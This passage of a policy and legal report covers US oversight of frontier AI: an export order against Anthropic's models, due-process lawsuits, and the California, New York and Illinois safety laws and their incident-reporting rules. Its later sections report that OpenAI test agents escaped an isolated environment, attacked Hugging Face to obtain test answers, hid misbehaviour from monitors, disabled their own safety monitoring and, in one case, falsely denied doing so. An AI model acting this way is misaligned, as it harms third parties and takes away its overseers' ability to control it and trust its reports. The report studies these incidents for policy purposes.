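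Trump's current executive order, dated 2 June 2026, set up the voluntary scheme for sharing models with the government. R Street reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of frontier models. R Street argues that Lutnick's letter ten days later amounted to the mandatory regime Trump had just rejected.

Congress can demand explanations without relying on any of these statutes. Its committees may subpoena documents and witnesses for inquiries that serve a valid legislative purpose, and they can ask executives in public why their company made a decision. Congress always has this power, but using it takes political will. Individual members cannot issue subpoenas, so Anthropic could lawfully have ignored the letter that twenty-two representatives sent to Amodei in August. If a witness defies a subpoena, the chamber can vote to refer the case for criminal prosecution,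 but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. An administration satisfied with a developer's private assurances may not be eager to prosecute.

### The government's duties under the export statute

Ordinary federal agencies must also explain themselves. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires them to publish proposed rules for comment and to give brief grounds when they deny a written request, and courts can overturn decisions that are unlawful or arbitrary. Congress exempted nearly all of Commerce's export work from these provisions in section 4821, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4821*. The previous export statute had a similar exemption, and ACUS, the federal agency that advises on administrative procedure, called licensing decisions under it "final and unreviewable".

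The exemption removes what might otherwise be a developer's best argument. An agency that departs from three advisory opinions must ordinarily acknowledge and explain the change, but a developer cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to make Commerce do so in an export case.

Developers still have some procedural rights, but only late in the process. If the bureau intends to refuse a licence, its regulations require it to tell the applicant why, as specifically as national security permits. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. Before imposing a civil penalty for breaking export law, the department must offer a hearing on the record. A developer that obeys the letter and doesn't apply for a licence has no statutory right to an explanation.

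Officials can also avoid explaining themselves to the rest of the government. PolicyRisk's summary of section 4821 describes a duty to notify two congressional committees, and explain why, before changing the export regulations, but a letter to one company does not change those regulations. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order against Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. S&P Global reports that he said is-informed letters do not require formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications.

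Kessler may well be right about is-informed letters in general, but his answer fits poorly with Lutnick's use of section 4817. Under that section, several agencies are supposed to identify a technology before the Secretary controls it. Unless they had already identified models like Fable 5, the lack of interagency review is a reason to doubt that the section applied.

At the same hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules for everyone. Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". In their 18 June letter, which did not oblige Lutnick to answer, the four House members had asked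 whether Anthropic received the facts and a chance to repair the model before the order. A court would ask a similar question in a due process case.

Section 4821 does not exempt the department from the Constitution. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak clearly to keep constitutional claims out of court. A developer can therefore argue that officials took away a protected interest without due process, or punished it for its speech. It can also argue that the Secretary acted wholly outside the statute, although courts rarely accept this argument.

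### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued the government over the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform. Legion argued that the order exceeded Commerce's powers under the export statute. It also argued that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has shielded from controls under a separate statute on economic emergencies. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

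Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and Legion had dropped the case by the end of July. No court ruled on whether remote use of a model is an export. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

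The government can often end an export case by withdrawing the restriction, whether or not it means to. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed an exporter's appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment after the State Department dropped its policy of denying the company licences. The next developer might avoid that result by arguing that Commerce could impose controls again, especially as Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them on Anthropic. But the developer would have to keep paying for the lawsuit after getting its product back.

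### What courts have required in supply-chain cases

The same appeals court described the government's duties more clearly on 18 August 2026, in a case about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. The Defense Department had put Hesai on a public list of Chinese military companies, which made it ineligible for certain contracts and grants. Writing for the court in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held that the listing triggered due process because it both damaged the company's reputation and took away its legal right to compete for government work like anyone else. The department should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond, at least in writing, before making a final decision.

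The government may postpone these steps if it makes a "particularized" showing that early notice would harm national security. A general appeal to national security is not enough. The department argued that advance notice might let companies conceal their foreign ties, but Garcia found no explanation of how this would happen with Hesai, which already knew of the department's interest. He also rejected the argument that Hesai had to show what evidence it would have offered, because without a proper process the court could not assume that an answer would have made no difference.

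Nine days later a federal court in California applied this standard to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The Pentagon had wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The formal designation followed in early March.

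The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote it after the government had taken two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. He warned mainly that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not do this because it has no access to models once the Pentagon has deployed them. The government offered no contrary evidence and stopped relying on the claim.

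This mistake is the best practical argument for letting a developer respond. The court found that Anthropic "could have readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if officials had told it about their concerns. The company learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. The court held that the government had shown no urgency that justified acting before the company could respond, and that it had denied Anthropic due process.

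The California court found other faults. The Pentagon's own regulations required a different office from Michael's to assess the risk. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record discussed any. During the lawsuit, the government also changed its main reason from a shutdown during an operation to possible sabotage in a future version of Claude. The court concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

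A developer facing an export order could use this decision's findings on due process and retaliation, which rest on the Constitution. It could not use the findings on missing procedures and arbitrary reasoning, because those depend on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted Commerce's export work from that Act.

Anthropic lost a parallel case a month later. Hegseth had also excluded the company under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which requires challenges to go directly to the appeals court in Washington. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026) that the department had "ample support" for its decision. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once, and a dispute over an overseas operation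 had left officials unsure whether it would perform when they needed it.

The majority also rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, then given the company a fair chance to contest it. The statute ordinarily requires notice before a decision, but an agency head can delay notice when there is an urgent national security interest. On retaliation, Katsas found that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI.

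The two rulings are easier to reconcile on what the government had to show than on when it had to give its reasons. In the California case, the government had to show that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, while the statute in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might do so. Both courts accepted that Anthropic was entitled to notice, reasons and a chance to answer, but they disagreed on whether it had to receive them before the government acted. That question may not be settled, since the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

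For a developer that has just received an export order, this difference could matter more than the final judgment. The California court suspended the Pentagon's actions early in the case, but the Washington court refused to in April. It weighed the needs of an active military conflict against what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A developer that sues in Washington, as Legion did, may therefore have to keep its model off the market for months before learning whether the order was lawful.

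It is also uncertain whether Lutnick's June order would trigger due process. He wrote to Anthropic privately rather than putting it on a public blacklist, and the Supreme Court has long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. But the order also disrupted Anthropic's business with customers inside the United States. In *Hesai*, Garcia noted that his court had already required similar safeguards when the President blocked a company's acquisitions on national security grounds.

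If due process applied, officials would have struggled to argue that notice itself was dangerous, because they spent the afternoon of 12 June telling Anthropic about the threat by telephone. They could argue more plausibly that every extra hour left the model open to foreign intelligence services. But the calls would not have met the standard in *Hesai*, since Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence and a letter without specifics. Under the September decision, officials might have needed only to give Anthropic their reasons promptly afterwards and listen to its reply. The two sides met within days, but neither has published a written account of the government's evidence.

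## Published safety frameworks and model reports under US state law

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and to report on each new model. The state obtains these explanations without restricting any models, whereas the Commerce Department received Anthropic's explanation after taking two models off the market.

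Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, the year before. It would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which based its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on the principle of "trust but verify". According to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the report advises developers to publish the risks they find, perhaps including evidence of misuse and the results of red-teaming, in which a company attacks its own model to find weaknesses. Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, drew on the report when he expanded the bill in July 2025 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The final text has detailed rules on what developers must disclose but very few on how anyone checks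 those disclosures.

### Who has to explain, and about what

SB 53 covers a company once it starts training a model that will pass 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The $500 million revenue threshold for large developers includes their affiliates' revenues. Only large developers need a safety framework. Other covered developers must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

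The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
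- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition probably leaves out much of what Anthropic and the government argued about in June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to help them find software flaws. A hacker who uses a model as an assistant and directs the attack personally provides human oversight, so on a literal reading the harm falls outside the definition, however large. Developers may still cover such misuse in their frameworks, and OpenAI's sets cybersecurity thresholds, but SB 53 does not clearly require it.

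### What the framework must describe

A large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects. The three that bear most directly on model-security decisions are the security of weights, the review of safeguards and internal use. Another three concern risk assessment, namely the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards that follow from them and the use of outside assessors. The other four concern management, and cover adopting industry standards, updating the framework, responding to incidents and making sure that staff carry out the procedures.

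The developer must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" most naturally means that the developer has not published the weights. If so, the duty covers a model like Fable 5, which Anthropic sells access to but keeps on its own servers.

The developer must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments, and the adequacy of its safeguards, when it decides to release a model or use one extensively in-house. This is the closest the legislature came to requiring developers to explain their release decisions. But the framework describes the procedure for deciding, so a reader can't learn from it why a particular model passed.

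The framework has to cover how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the systems meant to oversee it.

The word "approaches" creates only a weak requirement. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. They need only say whether they deal with catastrophic risks and, if so, how. On that reading, a developer that never uses outside assessors can comply by saying so. A developer could also write that only staff who need the weights can access them, without saying whether that means ten people or a thousand.

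However, a large developer must comply with whatever it publishes. This makes a voluntary safety policy enforceable, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the policy vague, because a precise promise is easier to break.

### Reports on particular models

A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Developers may put all this in the system card, a technical document they already tend to publish with a model.

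A release to a few customers requires a report if they receive the model mainly to use it rather than to evaluate it. Anthropic's offer of Mythos 5 to selected partners would therefore require one. A developer doesn't have to report on a model that it keeps inside the company, even if that model is more capable than any on sale.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are exempt from the public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Officials thus learn something about models the public doesn't know exist, but only what the developer has assessed and chosen to include.

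Two OpenAI models still in development exposed this gap in the summer of 2026, when they escaped a test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without triggering any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, a year after lobbying against the bill. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) suspected that the company might also want to hinder its competitors, though the gap exists whatever its motives.

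### When a developer must give reasons

Most of these duties require a developer to report facts. It must give reasons mainly on two occasions, apart from stating in an incident report why the event qualifies.

A large developer has 30 days to publicly justify a material change to its framework, so it can relax a rule first and explain afterwards. The legislature set no test for the justification, so pointing out that competitors have relaxed their rules would satisfy the text as well as a technical argument would. Developers also don't have to give reasons for the first version of a framework, for leaving a framework unchanged while models become more dangerous, or for any decision made under a framework. If Anthropic published a rule about the width of its classifiers' safety margin, it would have to justify changing the rule but not the margin it chose for Fable 5.

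The other occasion is when a developer redacts part of a published document. It must then describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not expressly give anyone a right to read the full text. The obvious use of the retained text is as evidence if the Attorney General investigates, since a developer that redacted too much cannot claim that the original no longer exists.

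### False statements and penalties

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The good-faith exception protects a statement only if it was also reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive who honestly but carelessly repeats a wrong test result could still put the company in breach.

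The exception covers only statements, so a large developer that misreads its own framework might be excused for announcing that it had complied but still be liable for not complying.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. The ban on false statements also covers smaller developers, but the law's penalties apply only to large ones.

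### Disputes over developers' own frameworks

Around the time Newsom signed SB 53, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that Elon Musk's company xAI had violated its August 2025 safety policy by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so it could not penalise xAI for the violation.

The question is much harder when the framework is ambiguous, as a dispute in February 2026 shows. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classified as "High" in cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release and had therefore broken California law.

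OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had written in the safety report released with the model that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

A framework offers little protection if the developer can settle its ambiguities on the day it releases the model in question, though OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant. OpenAI had to publish a justification within 30 days only if its clarification materially changed the framework rather than restating what it had always meant. SB 53 does not define a material modification, and the Midas Project could not take the question to court because only the Attorney General can.

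After the Hugging Face attack, critics raised a more serious version of the same complaint. OpenAI's framework requires the company to have certain safeguards before it continues developing a model that reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the internal model looked "awfully like" it had met the Critical criteria. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have the required safeguards before going further. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to answer him or assign any official to ask those questions.

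In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project complains that companies both write the safety standards and grade their own work against them. There is a respectable case against having the state write the standards instead. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A legislature that had set a safeguard standard in September 2025 would probably have chosen the wrong one. This is a reason to keep technical requirements out of statutes, but it is not a reason to bar officials from asking a developer what its own words mean.

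### Who can question the answer

SB 53 does not expressly authorize any official to reject a framework, ask what a vague passage means or demand the tests behind a summary. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports and may pass them to other authorities. Its stated duties for the internal-use summaries are to receive them and keep them secure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation concluded in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

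The legislature did strengthen whistleblower protections. A developer may not retaliate against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the Attorney General about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53. Such an employee could reveal that a framework describes a review that nobody carries out, which an outsider could not discover by reading the framework.

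Attorney General Rob Bonta also has investigative powers outside SB 53. He began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that he wanted more detail about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose. A California official can therefore demand an explanation of model security using the same powers he would use with any company under investigation.

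Bonta was dissatisfied with the reply and sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company had answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, so it had evidently disclosed something more. If Bonta's allegations are accurate, a developer under subpoena disclosed an important number but withheld the details officials would need to understand it.

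Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards, which is the kind of conduct SB 53 addresses. Yet the title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws instead. This may be partly because he is also asking for an injunction, and under SB 53 he could recover only a penalty for such violations. SB 53 may still matter to the case, because the state's unfair competition law can also cover violations of other statutes.

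The most substantial study of SB 53 since its passage is *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November. It found that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed had since been documented. Models had exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. The study is mainly a guide to implementing the law and does not present the law's first year as a success or a failure. According to the study, California still has to decide how much detail a framework should contain, which companies to include and how to sort information about incidents. It recommends that the state build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

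Singer and colleagues say SB 53 empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. The law's text supports this only weakly, since the powers to verify are mostly the Attorney General's ordinary powers. Their call for a "robust verification ecosystem" also suggests that much of the verification system has yet to be built. One contributor has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, where they will see how verification works in practice.

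### New York and Illinois

Two other states have copied California's model and added to it where it is weakest. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

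The amendments brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53. They replaced a test based on computing costs with a $500 million revenue threshold, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must implement, publish and follow a framework, and Davis Polk (2026) adds that developers will also have to file disclosures.

New York differs most in giving a regulator the power to make rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that this power belongs to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only about which federal incident-reporting regimes can substitute for the state's own. The New York office might be able to specify how much detail a framework needs, or what evidence must accompany a summary.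 It could then ask follow-up questions, a role SB 53 gives to no one. It is impossible to tell whether the office will do so before the law is in force.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The revenue threshold is again $500 million. The duties to make disclosures to the state and protect whistleblowers start when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

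An auditor could settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex much better than a watchdog reading public documents, at least if the developer has to open its records. But the audit would check whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer that promised little could pass and still have poor security. The audit should therefore be most useful against a developer that promised a lot and did less than it promised.

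Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three laws to work as a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states. If federal attempts to displace state AI laws fail, a developer may well write one framework for the whole country. The Illinois auditor would then check the same document that Californians read.

California has started to move in the same direction. Moses lists two further state laws on auditing. SB 813 creates state-credentialed auditors, with criteria for choosing them due by May 2027, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend, within two months, whether to make independent verification mandatory and place auditors inside companies. Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December.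 Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that one of them, AB 1, would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

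## Reporting incidents to governments

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state. These explanations should be among the easier ones to obtain, because the event has already happened and the developer has the records. But California learned of the best-known incident from OpenAI's own announcement. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face.

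### What a developer must report in California

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident in four ways:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

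Only the deception definition covers an event that has not caused harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California unless someone was hurt as a result.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition than its reporting provisions do, one that includes a theft of weights that causes only property damage or loss. The wider definition helps determine which employees are protected but doesn't affect what companies must report. The difference may be a drafting error, but it means an employee can qualify for protection because their job is to guard against a kind of theft that the company need not report.

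The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company whose poor monitoring delays discovery gets more time. It is unclear whether "discovering" means learning of the event or recognising that it qualifies as a reportable incident. In a deception case, the two readings could put the deadline weeks apart, because staff may need that long with the logs to decide whether the model misled them.

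If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But this duty applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident. When a developer loses control of a model that is about to injure someone for the first time, nobody has been hurt yet, so on a literal reading the duty applies only if the model has also deceived the developer. The rule therefore mostly helps when harm has begun and is likely to continue.

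In the report, the developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. For the reasons, the developer has to say which legal definition applies, but not why its safeguards failed or why it had thought them good enough. It may file an amended report if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

Developers file incident reports through a secure portal that is also open to the public, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A company attacked by someone else's model could therefore report the attack itself. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

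The office or the Attorney General may then pass a developer's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security. From January 2027 the office must also produce a yearly summary that names no companies. The Legislature did not give the office power to demand the logs, order a repair or stop a test. If the office accepts a federal reporting rule in place of its own, the federal rule need not require developers to send anything to California.

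### Deadlines under other laws

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets a deadline in days for each type of incident. It also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, although the Act's definition does not mention such breaches.

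A developer that follows the Code has to explain much more about an incident than a developer reporting to California. It updates the authorities at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then it should have described the chain of events and analysed the root cause.

AI companies must also follow general rules on cyberattacks and data breaches. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to report personal data breaches to a data protection authority. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires reports from companies in critical sectors, but only once the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has a final rule in force. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity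 incidents to investors on Form 8-K.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
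| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York State |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident, by type | After learning of the model's involvement: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As under Article 55 |
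| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Data protection authority |
| CIRCIA (once CISA's rule is in force) | Substantial cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours after reasonably believing it occurred | CISA |
| SEC, Form 8-K | Material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days after deciding that it is material | Investors, through a public filing |

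The general rules require the organisation whose systems or data are attacked to report the incident, because legislators could reasonably assume that the attacker would be a criminal who would never file a report. This leaves a gap when the intruder is an AI developer's own model. The developer is a lawful company that could report the attack, but these rules mostly do not require it to. The SEC's definition includes incidents conducted through a company's own systems, but only if they endanger those systems or the information on them. A listed developer whose agents broke into another company would not have to file for that reason alone.

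### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that it meant to keep isolated from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face's servers over roughly two and a half days. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, that 700 of them joined the attack, and that they were essentially trying to steal the answers to the test. The independent evaluator METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). On either account, OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of a test but had not told them to attack another company.

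The public broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI by then, according to a letter from Republican state attorneys general described in Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The attorneys general relied on public reports, so their letter is not independent evidence of the sequence. If this sequence is right, federal investigators heard about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

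OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. On 26 August it published a technical report acknowledging that the agents had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. The damage at Hugging Face seems to have been limited. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites Hugging Face's finding that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

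### Whether the intrusion met California's definitions

The definition covering model weights does not apply, because Hugging Face's findings do not include the theft of a frontier model's weights and there are no reports of injuries.

OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but the definition of loss of control also requires death or bodily injury. Financial damage of any size does not count, so the definition would also exclude an uncontrolled model that bankrupted a company without hurting anyone.

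The definition based on catastrophic risk comes closer to covering the incident, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But access to five datasets is far below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It would be a strained reading to say that any "harm" is enough once such a risk has materialised. The legislature set no minimum for the harm itself, but a risk of a billion-dollar loss has not materialised if the loss was small.

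That leaves deception, where the developer need not wait for any injury or damage. The answer depends on three questions.

The most difficult condition is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Escaping from a closed environment subverts the developer's controls, but a model can do that without misleading anyone. Tricking Hugging Face's systems would not count either, because the model has to deceive its own developer. The agents would probably meet this condition if they disguised their activity so that OpenAI's monitoring would miss it, but probably not if they acted in plain view and OpenAI failed to look. According to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), California's lawyers say that OpenAI's models conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors. The California Department of Justice also alleges in the complaint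 that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the escape in the preceding weeks.

It is also unclear whether the exception for evaluations applies. OpenAI was running an evaluation at the time, but the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test encourages a model to use any available trick to get past barriers, but that would stretch the exception to cover nearly every security test.

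Finally, the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack that nobody had ordered, which is good evidence of such a risk even though the attack did little damage. OpenAI could point out that the agents had a narrow aim connected with their test, but a developer cannot count on the next group choosing an equally harmless target.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI published its technical report sixteen days later. Snow may well have been right, but the deception question depends on details that the developer had and the public did not have at the time of the hearing.

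His statement does not settle whether OpenAI filed a report anyway, and the public cannot request one. If the intrusion qualified and OpenAI discovered it by the day of its announcement, the deadline was 5 August at the latest. A 72-hour rule like New York's would have required a report by 24 July.

Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the attack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A model breaking into another company is serious enough to investigate and rare enough that reporting it would not overwhelm officials. High thresholds are usually defended on the grounds that officials would otherwise receive more reports than they could read, most of them trivial. That is a reasonable objection to reporting every refused request or failed test, but it does not justify leaving out break-ins.

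### OpenAI's later disclosures

After July, OpenAI began to publish other cases. Fortune counted 19 by mid-October, most from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, October 2026). The California Department of Justice lists attacks on databases of code that many applications use, on public information websites and on foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. In another case, groups of agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

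OpenAI had no evident legal duty to publish most of these cases. Its disclosures gave officials and the public facts that SB 53 had not produced. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's first announcement. But a company that publishes voluntarily decides which cases to include, how to describe them and when to release them. Readers could not tell whether the 19 were all of OpenAI's cases or a small share of them.

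Two cases that OpenAI described in October come closer to meeting the definition of deception than the Hugging Face attack does. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

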